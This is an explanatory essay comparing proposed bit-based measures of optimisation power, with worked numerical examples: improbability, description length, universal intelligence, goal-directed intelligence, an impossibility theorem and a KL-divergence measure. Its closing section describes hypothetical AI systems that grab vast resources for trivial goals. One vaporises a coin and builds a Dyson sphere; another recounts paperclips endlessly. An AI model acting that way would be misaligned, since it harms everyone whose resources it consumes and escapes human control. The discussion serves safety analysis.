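John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, takes a different route to bits, through the theory of codes. An efficient code gives short strings to common messages and long strings to rare ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the letter E. If someone designs an ideal code for outcomes with probabilities q, the string for outcome x has a length of −log₂ q(x) bits. If the outcomes actually occur with probabilities p, the average length is

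H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

This is the cross-entropy of p and q. It is smallest when p favours the outcomes to which the code gives short strings.

Wentworth picks a code that gives the shortest strings to the most desirable outcomes. A builder's code might describe a world with a finished house briefly and a world with a pile of lumber at length, so that building the house shortens the description. To get such a code from a utility function, set q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The string for x then has a length of log₂ Z − u(x), and the average length is

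H(p, q) = log₂ Z − EU

Since log₂ Z is the same whatever the optimiser does, each additional unit of expected utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. In the eight-state system, Z is 255, so X4 takes 3.99 bits to describe and X6 takes 1.99. Moving from X4 to X6 gains two units of utility, so it shortens the description by 2 bits. The same move counts as 1 bit under the improbability measure.

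If we double every utility, the move saves 4 bits, although the preferences haven't changed. Wentworth acknowledges that a single set of preferences fits a whole family of codes, one for each choice of unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that this isn't a useful way to measure optimisation power in bits, since the extra bits are just extra utility. They are right about this number, which measures a solution's value but not its rarity.

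Wentworth was more interested in what the translation reveals about goals. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, the average number of bits the best possible code would need. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, which measures how far p departs from q. An optimiser can therefore lower the total by making the world more predictable or by making it resemble the target distribution q. When the entropy is fixed, only the resemblance matters, and an expected-utility maximiser is trying to make the world look like a particular model. Two commenters noted that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already turned preferences into probabilities in much the same way.

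Picturing optimisation as resemblance to a target distribution can mislead when the optimiser controls the entropy. In the eight-state system, reproducing the target distribution exactly takes 1.96 bits on average, but reaching X7 with certainty takes only 0.99 bits. Another commenter observed that an optimiser with a free choice puts all the probability on the best state. Wentworth avoids this by redescribing the problem. If the optimiser can settle a result by tossing a coin or rolling a die, the description can include both the toss and the roll every time, so the entropy is the same whichever it uses.

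Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, asked how the translation could work for someone who wants as many paperclips as possible, since utility then has no upper limit but no string can be shorter than zero bits. The translation works because only differences in length matter. If the world can hold at most 10 paperclips, and each is worth one unit of utility, a world with none takes about 11 bits and a world with 10 takes about 1. If it can hold 1,000, the same two worlds take about 1,001 and 991 bits. The difference is 10 bits in both cases and for any higher limit.

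Another exchange shows how easily the two quantities are confused. A commenter imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which a random quarter are bad and the rest good. Ruling out the bad states shrinks the space by only 0.42 bits, even if those states are terrible. Wentworth called this a feature, because the target is large and easy to hit, and added that compression, unlike utility alone, gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. That is true of the 0.42 bits, but they come from the improbability measure. Wentworth's own formula gives 1 bit for moving from a bad state to a good one if their utilities are 0 and 1, and 100 bits if their utilities are 0 and 100.

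One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped that behaviour might set the unit of utility. Real systems probably choose better options more often without always choosing the best. If a system chooses each option with a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is the option's utility, then an option it chooses eight times as often as another is 3 units better. Nobody in the thread knew where such a scale would come from in general, and it would measure the system's reliability rather than the stakes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) explicitly measures predictability. It counts a choice as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system optimises a given utility function. A system that always presses the better of two buttons is equally predictable whether the difference between them is a cent or a fortune.

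The table gives each proposal's score for reaching X6, first with the original utilities and then with one extreme state. Altair's measure appears in the form that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use for a single comparison, which is the gain divided by the size of the default expected utility.

| Measure | Utilities 0 to 7 | X7 worth 7,000 | X0 worth −7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
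| Gain in expected utility | 2.5 | −872 | 878 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 1.09 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Altair's relative gain | 0.71 | −0.99 | 1.01 |
| Share of default utility (bits) | 1.11 | 0.003 | 1.81 |
| Description length saved (bits) | 2.5 | −872 | 878 |

The measure in the third row works best, since it changes sign when X6 becomes worse than a random draw and doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. But when X0 is a disaster, X6 and X7 both score only 0.38. Almost all of that score comes from avoiding X0, which any of the other seven states would do.

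### Averaging over environments

All these formulas score one result or one choice. A score for a whole agent also has to combine its performance on many problems. Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proposed such a score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They put the agent in every computable environment that pays out a limited total reward, and add up the expected rewards with a weight for each environment:

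Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.

In an example with only three environments, the complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, so the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 1, 0.5 and 0 in them, and agent B earns 0.8, 0.5 and 1. A's weighted total is 0.313 and B's is 0.294. A ranks higher even though it fails completely in the third environment, which B masters.

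The score measures value, and its bits describe how complex the environments are, not how improbable the agent's success was. An environment that gives every agent a reward of 0.99, whatever it does, adds as much to the score of an agent that does nothing as to that of a highly capable one. This can't change the ranking, but it shows that a high score needn't reflect a difficult achievement. The arbitrary zero and unit of utility aren't a problem here, because the environment gives rewards on a fixed scale, but this means the agent's own preferences play no part.

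In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky considers but rejects defining intelligence as the average utility a system can achieve. This definition would let an observer compare one system's performance on different occasions, as long as its utility function stayed the same. But he wanted to compare minds that want different things, and to recognise a mind by watching it, before knowing what it wants. He thought that measuring rarity helps because it depends on how common solutions worth 80 units of utility are, without presuming that they are twice as good as solutions worth 40.

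Legg and Hutter's weights raise their own difficulties. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in the simpler ones. The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a suitable machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any single environment, with the influence of the others as small as one likes. For example, a machine could run one chosen environment whenever a program begins with 1, and run any other only if the program begins with fifty zeros. The chosen environment would then have a weight of 1/2, and all the others together would weigh less than 2^-50.

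Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice of machine, for instance to the one with the fewest internal states. Even then, nobody could compute the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly, and develops an approximation for that purpose.

### Value to rank, rarity to score

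In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses expected utility only to rank plans, and scores each plan according to the fraction of plans that rank at least as high. If exactly one plan in 1,024 is best, choosing it scores 10 bits. If that plan has an expected utility of 81, the score is the same whether the next best plan has 80 or 8.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reinvented a version of this, which scores an optimiser by the share of default outcomes that are at least as good as its expected utility. If default utilities follow a bell curve and the optimiser raises expected utility by one standard deviation, that share is 16%, which gives about 2.7 bits. Another participant objected that this keeps only the order of the outcomes, and the commenter conceded. The objection holds when the result is certain, but the sizes of the utilities can affect a gamble's score,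 only by changing its rank among the outcomes. With the original utilities, an equal chance of X4 or X7 has an expected utility of 5.5, so X6 and X7 both beat it and it scores 2 bits. If X7 is worth ten trillion, only X7 beats the gamble, which then scores 3 bits.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy applied the idea to policies, complete rules for choosing an action after any sequence of observations. Kosoy wanted to know whether behaviour alone can show that a policy pursues a goal. It isn't enough that the policy is the best one for some goal, since every policy is the best at doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, therefore charges for complicated goals and beliefs:

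g = L − K(U) − D

L is the length in bits of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy at achieving the goal U. K(U) is the length of the shortest description of the goal. D is a KL divergence that measures how much special information the agent's beliefs contain. Kosoy uses whichever goal and beliefs make g largest.

Suppose the shortest program that matches a certain chess player is 1,000,000 bits long, while the rules and aim of chess take 2,000 bits to describe and the player's beliefs take another 500. Then g is at least 997,500. If the only goal that fits a policy is "do exactly this", describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself, and g is about zero. Subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's requirement that a hypothesis about a mind shorten the description of what one observes.

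L is close to an improbability score. A program whose digits were picked at random would have roughly a 2^−L chance of producing a policy that does at least as well. Kosoy notes that, with the goal and beliefs fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. Unlike Legg and Hutter's score, it changes by at most a constant when the reference machine changes.

A measure based on program length alone assigns a low score to a brute-force solution, such as the one to the million-variable satisfiability formula. Kosoy's other version therefore also counts memory and the logarithm of running time. A search through 2^n possibilities then adds about n bits, as much as writing an n-bit answer directly into the program.

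Armstrong's complaint still applies to both versions. Suppose every policy shorter than a million bits succeeds with probability at most 0.99, and a longer one succeeds with probability 0.990001. The longer policy can have a g of nearly a million even though it raises the probability of success by only one in a million. Value determines which policies count as equally good, but g measures only how rare those policies are.

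### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" divides bits, which measure rarity, by the resources used, including computation. It uses the value of solutions only to rank them, and the bits are calculated from that ranking.

Suppose a program on a phone gets 20 bits from one joule of energy, and a supercomputer gets 30 bits on the same problem from 1,000 joules. The phone scores 20 bits per joule and the supercomputer 0.03, yet the supercomputer hit a target about a thousand times smaller. A commenter made a similar comparison and argued that people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, because in ordinary English "intelligent" refers to power, not efficiency.

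It is also unclear what should count as a resource in the denominator. A later commenter considered using energy, but pointed out that its usefulness depends on its form and on who has it, just as a diamond doesn't help someone dying of thirst. Defining a resource as whatever an intelligent agent can use to steer the future would make the definition of intelligence circular.

Yudkowsky gave no formula for the "cross-domain" part that would combine scores from different domains. No optimiser can do well in every possible universe, so somebody has to decide which ones count, as Legg and Hutter do with their weights. Adding up the bits wouldn't capture what Yudkowsky meant either. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, at chess, but without the rules of the match, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes far less optimisation than winning at chess,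 but it happens in a domain where Deep Blue could do nothing to stop him.

Another commenter thought the word "efficient" was unnecessary, because anyone who cares about resources can include them in the objective function. A delivery company, for instance, could subtract the cost of computing a route from the money the route saves on fuel. A search that cost more than it saved would then have a negative value, even if the route it found was very improbable.

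## Why no single number satisfies every demand

All of these measures go wrong somewhere. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a good measure should do and asked whether any formula could do all of it. They proved that six natural demands rule out every measure except expected utility on some chosen scale. Such a score measures value, so it can't also measure how rare a result is.

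### Six demands

The score OP(p, a, u) depends on the default distribution p, the distribution a that results from the optimiser's action, and the utility function u. There are finitely many outcomes. E_p(u) and E_a(u) are the expected utilities under p and a respectively.

| Demand | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Small enough changes in p, a or u change OP(p, a, u) as little as one likes |
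| Indifference to the unit | OP(p, a, αu) = OP(p, a, u) for every α > 0 |
| Indifference to the zero | OP(p, a, u + β) = OP(p, a, u) for every β |
| Zero for no change | OP(p, a, u) = 0 whenever E_a(u) = E_p(u) |
| Strict increase | OP(p, a, u) > OP(p, b, u) whenever E_a(u) > E_b(u) |
| Linearity | OP(p, ta + (1 − t)b, u) = t·OP(p, a, u) + (1 − t)·OP(p, b, u) for t from 0 to 1 |

The second and third demands exist because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. The fourth and fifth together make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Linearity means that an optimiser who tosses a coin to choose between two plans gets the average of their scores.

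The demand for linearity comes from an analogy with information theory. Claude Shannon measured the information in a single message by how improbable it was, and the entropy of a source is the average of this quantity over its messages. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted optimisation to work the same way, with a score for each outcome and an average of those scores for each action.

They added a seventh, informal demand that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly. A weird one would change, for example, when somebody adds an outcome that has no chance of happening.

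### Why only expected utility is left

Let f(x) be the score for reaching outcome x with certainty. By linearity, an action's score OP(p, a, u) is the average of f(x) under a. It remains to show that f is the original utility function on another scale.

In the system with eight equally likely states, X6 has a utility of 6. A gamble with a 6/7 chance of X7 and a 1/7 chance of X0 has an expected utility of 6 as well. Suppose X6 scored higher than this gamble. Shifting a tiny amount of the gamble's probability from X0 to X7 would lift its expected utility above 6, so by strict increase its score would have to overtake X6's. But by linearity, a tiny shift in probability changes the score only slightly, which isn't enough to close the gap. Shifting probability the other way shows that X6 can't score lower either. So

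f(X6) = 6/7 × f(X7) + 1/7 × f(X0)

Every outcome has a matching gamble between the best and the worst, just as Bangkok matched a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The scores therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against utility, f(x) = c·u(x) + d, with c positive. The default must score zero, which fixes d and leaves

OP(p, a, u) = c × (E_a(u) − E_p(u))

The multiplier c may depend on p and u. To satisfy the second and third demands, it must halve when every utility doubles and stay the same when every utility rises by a constant. Conversely, any such formula meets all six demands if c also varies continuously. The published proof reaches the same result using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit.

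Within a single problem, then, we can choose only the multiplier, c. If reaching X7 is to score 3, as it does on the improbability measure, c must be 6/7, because X7 is 3.5 above the default average. X6 then scores 2.14 instead of the improbability measure's 2, X4 scores 0.43 instead of 1, and X0 scores −3 instead of 0.

Likewise, in the problem where half of all solutions already have at least a 0.99 chance of success, a 101-bit solution can add little, and any measure that meets the six demands can credit it only in proportion to that small gain.

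The gain in standard deviations, the best of the earlier utility-based proposals, is one of these measures. It meets all six demands as long as the default leaves the resulting utility uncertain. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that a multiplier that depends on p and u in a subtler way might still be interesting, and they call the theorem only moderately strong evidence against the project. That seems fair for comparisons between problems, but no multiplier can make a comparison of two results in the same problem depend on how rare they are.

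The theorem needs a small repair: the continuity demand must make an exception for total indifference, or no measure could meet every demand on the list. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every action must score zero. When the utilities of an agent with real preferences are all shrunk towards zero, the second demand keeps an action's score fixed, but the limit is the indifferent agent, for which the score is zero.

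The example in the post has a similar problem. It divides the gain by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, so if an agent ranks those outcomes the other way round, the divisor is negative and improvements count as losses. Dividing by the utility of the best outcome minus that of the worst avoids this.

### What the improbability measure gives up

The proof relies mainly on linearity and strict increase. Together they are enough to force the score to be expected utility multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so a measure of anything else must violate at least one of them.

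If a gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' bits, the improbability measure satisfies linearity but not strict increase. The post's counterexample has three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4.

| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| An equal chance of the best and the worst | 2 | 0.79 |

The first action is better but scores lower. It leads to the middle outcome, which scores 0.58 bits, while the other action averages 0.79 bits because the best outcome scores 1.58 and the worst scores zero.

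The measure fails two other demands. An optimiser that changes nothing should score zero, but a random draw from the eight states averages 1.1 bits. The score should also vary continuously with utility, but it jumps at ties. If X5's utility rises from 5 towards 6, reaching X6 scores 2 bits until their utilities are equal, then drops to 1.42 because three states are now at least as good as X6. The measure meets the demands about the unit and zero of the utility scale, since it uses only the order of the outcomes.

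Among the earlier utility-based proposals, the share of default utility violates the same three demands, while Altair's relative gain violates the demand that the measure not depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set.

### KL divergence

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up linearity instead. The proposal starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether for good or ill, and the post uses KL divergence for this. For a distribution q and a default p,

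KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x) / p(x))

Someone weights a fair coin so that it lands heads 80% of the time. This makes heads 1.6 times as probable as before and tails 0.4 times as probable. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 0.68 and −1.32. The divergence is their average, weighted 80 to 20, which is 0.28 bits. If the coin always landed heads, the divergence would be 1 bit.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it adds up over independent problems, as the improbability measure does. The order of the distributions matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the default p is uniform over all eight states and q is uniform over X6 and X7, KL(q‖p) is 2 bits, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because p gives some probability to states that have none under q.

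Balsubramani's *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) traces the formula to a calculation that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1877. The chance that n independent draws from p have frequencies q is roughly 2^(−n·KL(q‖p)). For example, the probability of getting exactly 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 2^(−31). The formula accounts for 28 of those 31 bits, and the rest is a correction that matters less as n grows.

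### The least disturbance that does as well

An action can disturb the world a great deal without achieving much. Garrabrant's measure therefore ignores the disturbance that the action actually caused. It counts the smallest disturbance that would have produced at least as much expected utility:

OP(p, a, u) = the minimum of KL(q‖p) over all q with E_q(u) ≥ E_a(u)

In the post's words, any disturbance beyond this minimum was "wasted motion".

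To find the minimum, suppose the action achieves an expected utility of m, which is more than the default gives. We want the q that makes Σ q ln(q/p) as small as possible while its probabilities add up to 1 and its expected utility is m. (Natural logarithms make the algebra simpler and change only the unit.) The standard method, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a number to each condition, here μ and λ, and sets the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero:

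ln(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − μ − λu(x) = 0

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x)e^(λu(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best distribution multiplies each default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, and λ sets how steeply.

*On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) gives a short proof that nothing does better. Let g be any other distribution with the same expected utility. The logarithm of q/p is λu(x) − ln Z, so its average depends only on expected utility and is the same under g as under q. It follows that

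KL(g‖p) = KL(g‖q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term on the right can't be negative, so g is at least as far from the default as q.

Expected utility increases with λ, so exactly one λ works for each target that the outcomes allow, except certainty of the best outcome. If the default already reaches the target, λ is zero and the answer is the default, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. An action that does no better than the default therefore scores zero.

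### Securing a utility of 6

In the eight-state system, the default gives each state a probability of 12.5% and averages 3.5. Raising the average to 6 requires a λ of about 0.676, which makes each state 1.97 times as probable as the one below it.

| State | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
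| Reweighted probability | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 25.1% | 49.3% |

The KL divergence between the two rows is 1.01 bits, so securing a utility of 6 scores about 1.0 bit, compared with 2 bits on the improbability measure. An optimiser that forces the system into X6 causes 3 bits of disturbance, since it picks out one state in eight. That is almost 2 bits more than a utility of 6 requires. Choosing evenly among X5, X6 and X7 also gives an average utility of 6 but causes 1.42 bits of disturbance, which is closer to the minimum.

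| State reached for certain | Improbability (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.68 | 0 |
| X4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| X5 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| X6 | 2 | 1.01 |
| X7 | 3 | 3 |

Garrabrant's score for a certain outcome x never exceeds the improbability score. Garrabrant's score is the smallest divergence from the default among all the ways to do as well as x. One of those ways is to restrict the default to outcomes at least as good as x, and its divergence is exactly x's improbability.

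Garrabrant's measure also handles gambles better. An equal chance of X4 and X7 ties with X6 on the improbability measure, but Garrabrant's measure gives the gamble 0.60 bits and X6 1.01. However, his measure is not linear, because X4 and X7 score 0.03 and 3 bits separately, which average 1.52 rather than 0.60. In the analogy with Shannon, it resembles an entropy with no corresponding information content, since no set of scores for single outcomes can be averaged to give the scores for gambles.

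In a footnote, the authors suggest weakening linearity to convexity instead of dropping it, though they had not explored the idea. Under convexity, a mixture of two plans may score less than the average of their scores, but never more. The formula above already satisfies convexity, as the gamble between X4 and X7 illustrates.

There is a probabilistic reason why X6 scores 1 bit here and 2 bits on the other measure. Sanov's theorem, which Balsubramani presents as the general form of Boltzmann's calculation, says that the chance of n random draws averaging at least m shrinks like 2^(−n·KL), where KL is the same minimum divergence. Garrabrant's score is therefore the improbability, per draw, of a long run that does as well on average:

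| Random draws, averaging at least 6 | Improbability per draw (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 100 | About 1.05 |
| 1,000 | About 1.01 |

In a long run, good draws can make up for poor ones, which is impossible with a single draw. But an average of 7 requires every draw to be X7, so it takes 3 bits per draw however long the run is.

### Two faults in the construction

The post writes the divergence in the other order, as KL(p‖q). Its verbal description fits either order, but KL(p‖q) gives different scores: 1.07 bits for securing a utility of 6, and infinity for reaching X7 with certainty. The exponential formula and the link with Sanov's theorem both require KL(q‖p).

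MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that Garrabrant's measure meets every demand except linearity, but with KL(q‖p) it also violates continuity. Reaching X7 scores 3 bits if X7 is better than X6 by any amount, however small. If the two are equally good, an even mixture of them is as good as X7 alone, and the score drops to 2 bits.

The second fault concerns actions that make things worse. The formula gives them all zero, so the paper subtracts a second term, the least disturbance needed to get from the result back to something as good as the default. The resulting score violates strict increase. X3 for certain has an expected utility of 3, while a 60% chance of X0 and a 40% chance of X7 has an expected utility of 2.8. In the printed order, the least disturbance needed is 0.19 bits from X3 but only 0.03 bits from the gamble, because raising the chance of X7 to a half is enough. The gamble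 therefore scores higher, although it is the worse action. In the reverse order, X3 scores minus infinity.

A footnote to the post mentions an alternative that measures the smallest disturbance to the default needed to do as badly. This works because it depends only on expected utility. X3 then scores −0.03 and the gamble −0.07.

### The difficulty of a value

Garrabrant's measure does not answer Armstrong's complaint, even though it uses the sizes of utilities, ignores their zero and unit, and ranks any two improvements correctly. If X7 is worth 7 and X6 is worth 6.999, reaching X6 scores almost exactly 2 bits and reaching X7 scores 3, so the last thousandth of a unit of utility adds about one bit. If X7 is worth 7,000, reaching it still scores 3.

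Choosing another measure of disturbance wouldn't help. When a single state is best, only the distribution that makes this state certain has the maximum expected utility. The score is the disturbance the measure assigns to that distribution, and it doesn't depend on how much better the best state is than the others. In Armstrong's example, if the AI has found the single best solution, and a random draw would hit it with a probability of 2^-10,100, Garrabrant's measure gives that solution all 10,100 bits, even if it is barely better than the human one.

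The four shapes of the value curve show the same thing for results that aren't the best possible. The table gives Garrabrant's score for securing the value at 10 bits and at 100 bits.

| Distribution of value | Securing the value at 10 bits | Securing the value at 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded (evenly spread from 0.98 to 1) | 8.6 | 98.6 |
| Normal | 6.9 | 95.1 |
| Exponential | 5.8 | 92.4 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 0 | 0 |

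Going from 10 bits to 100 on the bounded curve raises the chance of success by 0.00002 and the score by 90. On the exponential curve, the same step raises the value by 62 times the average and the score by 87.

The zeros for the Pareto curve are exact. Its average is twice the minimum, and its value at 10 bits is 32 times the minimum. Adding a 15-in-a-million chance of drawing from the outcomes worth more than a million times the minimum raises the average to that level. This takes less than 0.001 bits of divergence, and drawing from further out in the tail takes even less. Since the exponential weights e^(λu) grow faster than the Pareto probabilities shrink, Z is infinite for every positive λ, and no minimiser exists. The finite problems in the post avoid this, but it matters for attempts to keep an AI safe by limiting its KL divergence from a default.

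So the score measures how hard it is to reach a given expected utility when the searcher may use any mixture of outcomes. For an optimiser whose results are uncertain, this captures search difficulty better than the original score does. It still doesn't measure solution value, and search difficulty and solution value can differ by as much as before.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* later used the same quantity as a measure of evidence. It scores a system by how much better a given goal predicts the system's choices than chance does. For a single decision with equally likely options, this score equals Garrabrant's measure whenever the system does better than chance. A system that reliably does worse than chance also scores positively, because its failures are just as predictable.

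In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. It scores 0.28 bits, the same as the weighted coin, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit.

The researchers also tested an agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best behaviour for each version. The score fell as the goal became easier, although the agent did as well as possible in each version. They explain that when more ways of behaving succeed, success is weaker evidence that anything was trying to reach the goal. Yudkowsky intended the improbability measure to provide this kind of evidence, and for that purpose it is not a defect that the score leaves out the stakes.

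### The job and the robbery

One reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned the demands. Someone who wants to maximise expected income could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fourth and fifth demands require it to score higher. The reader saw no reason to think the robbery takes less optimisation power.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel understood the general point to be that power should track how difficult a state of affairs is to achieve, not how desirable it is, and called this very reasonable. The reply offered two considerations against this. First, we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, so if you neither enjoy robbing people nor make much money from it, your ability to do it is less impressive, however hard it is. Second, what people get for themselves is some guide to how wide a range of options they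 had, whereas difficulty is a poor guide because people don't usually aim at difficult things for their own sake.

Suppose that by default a person has a 1/8 chance of a job paying $2,000 and a 1/1,024 chance of a successful robbery worth $500, and otherwise gets nothing. Utility is income in dollars.

| Measure (bits) | Job | Robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of what actually happened | 3 | 10 |
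| Improbability | 3 | 2.99 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 3 | About 0.08 |

Only the first row scores the robbery above the job, and it ignores what the person wants. The improbability measure also scores the robbery lower, because the job counts as an outcome at least as good. The reader's objection therefore applies to both Yudkowsky's measure and the new demands. Both concern how hard it is to achieve an outcome at least this good by any route, whereas the reader was asking how hard it is to bring about this particular event. A measure of that difficulty would score any elaborate act highly, even a pointless one.

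In the same thread, the authors said they would keep the demand that the measure not depend on the choice of unit or zero. They were more willing to drop the fourth and fifth demands, but thought anyone who did so would first need an argument about what the measure is for, because without one too many formulas would qualify.

They also doubted the project as a whole. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimisation directly, whereas a probability doesn't directly measure information. Or the right concept may have nothing to do with utility, as Altair argues. The analogy with Shannon might also put form over substance, and it might be more productive to look for a measure with definite uses in mind. One commenter took a position between the first two, holding that utility functions and optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense are both genuine concepts, and that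 maximising a utility function is a special case of optimisation with extra structure.

The authors suggested studying sequences of steps, where one might demand that the scores for successive steps add up to the score for the whole. Garrabrant's measure fails this test. Moving the eight-state system from its default to the reweighted distribution scores 1.01 bits, and moving it from there to X7 scores another 1.02, but going straight from the default to X7 scores 3. The gain in expected utility divided by the range from worst to best passes only because it is expected utility rescaled, and gains in expected utility add up across steps.

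## Whether an improbable solution is a dangerous one

Armstrong's complaint about bits was also a claim about danger, because he took a small gain in value as reassurance. Others might take a high score as a warning, since the optimiser did something that chance would almost never do. Both inferences need more premises than they appear to.

The inference from an improbable result to a dangerous optimiser takes at least five steps:

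1. Under the default distribution, a result this good was very improbable.
2. An optimiser therefore probably produced it.
3. An optimiser that can hit such a small target can also hit small targets in matters that people care about.
4. The results it aims at, or the means it uses, will harm people.
5. People won't be able to stop it.

The improbability measure shows only that the result was improbable. We can use Bayes' rule to infer that an optimiser produced it, provided that an optimiser was likely enough beforehand and likely to produce such a result. The rest of the argument for danger depends on the optimiser's range, its effects on others and its strength against resistance, none of which we can determine from the number of bits on a single problem, however large.

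### Harmless rarities and a fatal switch

A program that prints ten million identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power but is harmless. It can't optimise for anything else, it uses hardly any resources, and anyone can switch it off.

The weather gives a less artificial example. A forecast might specify whether it will rain on each of the thirty days of November. If rain has an even chance each day and the days are independent, that exact sequence has a default probability of 2^-30. A machine that aimed for this sequence and produced it would score 30 bits, yet the month would be no worse to live through than most other Novembers. Another sequence, equally improbable and with the same score, might flood a city or keep enough voters at home to change a close election.

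People would worry about a machine that could control the weather at will, even if it produced a pleasant November, because of what else it could do. The optimisation score for one harmless month doesn't measure that. If the machine can produce only that one month's weather, there may be little to fear.

Danger doesn't require a high score either. Suppose a machine controls a switch that launches a country's nuclear missiles when closed, and the switch has an even chance of closing by default. If the machine's goal is a launch and it causes one, it scores 1 bit. If the default chance were one in a million, the same launch would score 20 bits because it was less likely beforehand, but it would kill the same number of people.

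A system can be dangerous even when it fails. Armstrong later compared a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical one that wants to compose it while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. Armstrong gave the second system less optimisation power but thought it plausibly more dangerous, presumably because of what it might do to get to Andromeda. The measure scores the outcome a system actually reaches, and a system stuck on Earth has reached very little of what it wants. One reader was puzzled because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and should score more bits, which it would if the system succeeded.

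### Barely better by whose standard?

Armstrong's reassurance also depends on an unstated assumption. If the AI's solution is barely better than the human one, the AI gains little by using it. To conclude that nobody need fear the AI, we must assume that people lose little as well. But "barely better" is measured by the AI's objective, which may leave out the interests of the people harmed.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of an AI that has an enormous effect but a low score. The AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of the star's energy, to power an ongoing search of the universe for signs that it was tricked and the coin survived. Without the AI, the coin would have failed to land heads slightly more than half the time, because it might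 land on its edge. The AI therefore scores just under 1 bit, regardless of what it builds.

Some invented probabilities show how little the sphere adds. Garrabrant's measure, which can score uncertain results, is useful here:

| Plan | Chance that the coin doesn't land heads | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vaporise the coin | 0.999999 | 0.99998 |
| Vaporise the coin, build the sphere and keep checking | 0.999999999999 | Almost exactly 1 |

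If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the Dyson sphere adds about a millionth to the AI's expected utility. If it enclosed the Sun inside Earth's orbit, it would also cut off the sunlight that nearly all life on Earth depends on. The sphere is extremely improbable, but it adds no bits of its own to the AI's measured optimisation power, because the AI ranks worlds only by what happens to the coin.

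The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the summary in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, an agent wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when all ten seem to be finished, counting them again serves this goal better than stopping, because the agent can always become a little more certain of the number. It can therefore keep turning resources into equipment for checking, at everyone else's expense. Bostrom calls this failure infrastructure profusion.

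Doubt keeps the agent busy even with the coin and the paperclips, which both look like modest goals it could finish. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists this kind of activity among strategies that serve many different goals. An agent gathers evidence to decide between credible hypotheses, and widens its sensory bandwidth where relevant parts of the environment are unknown.

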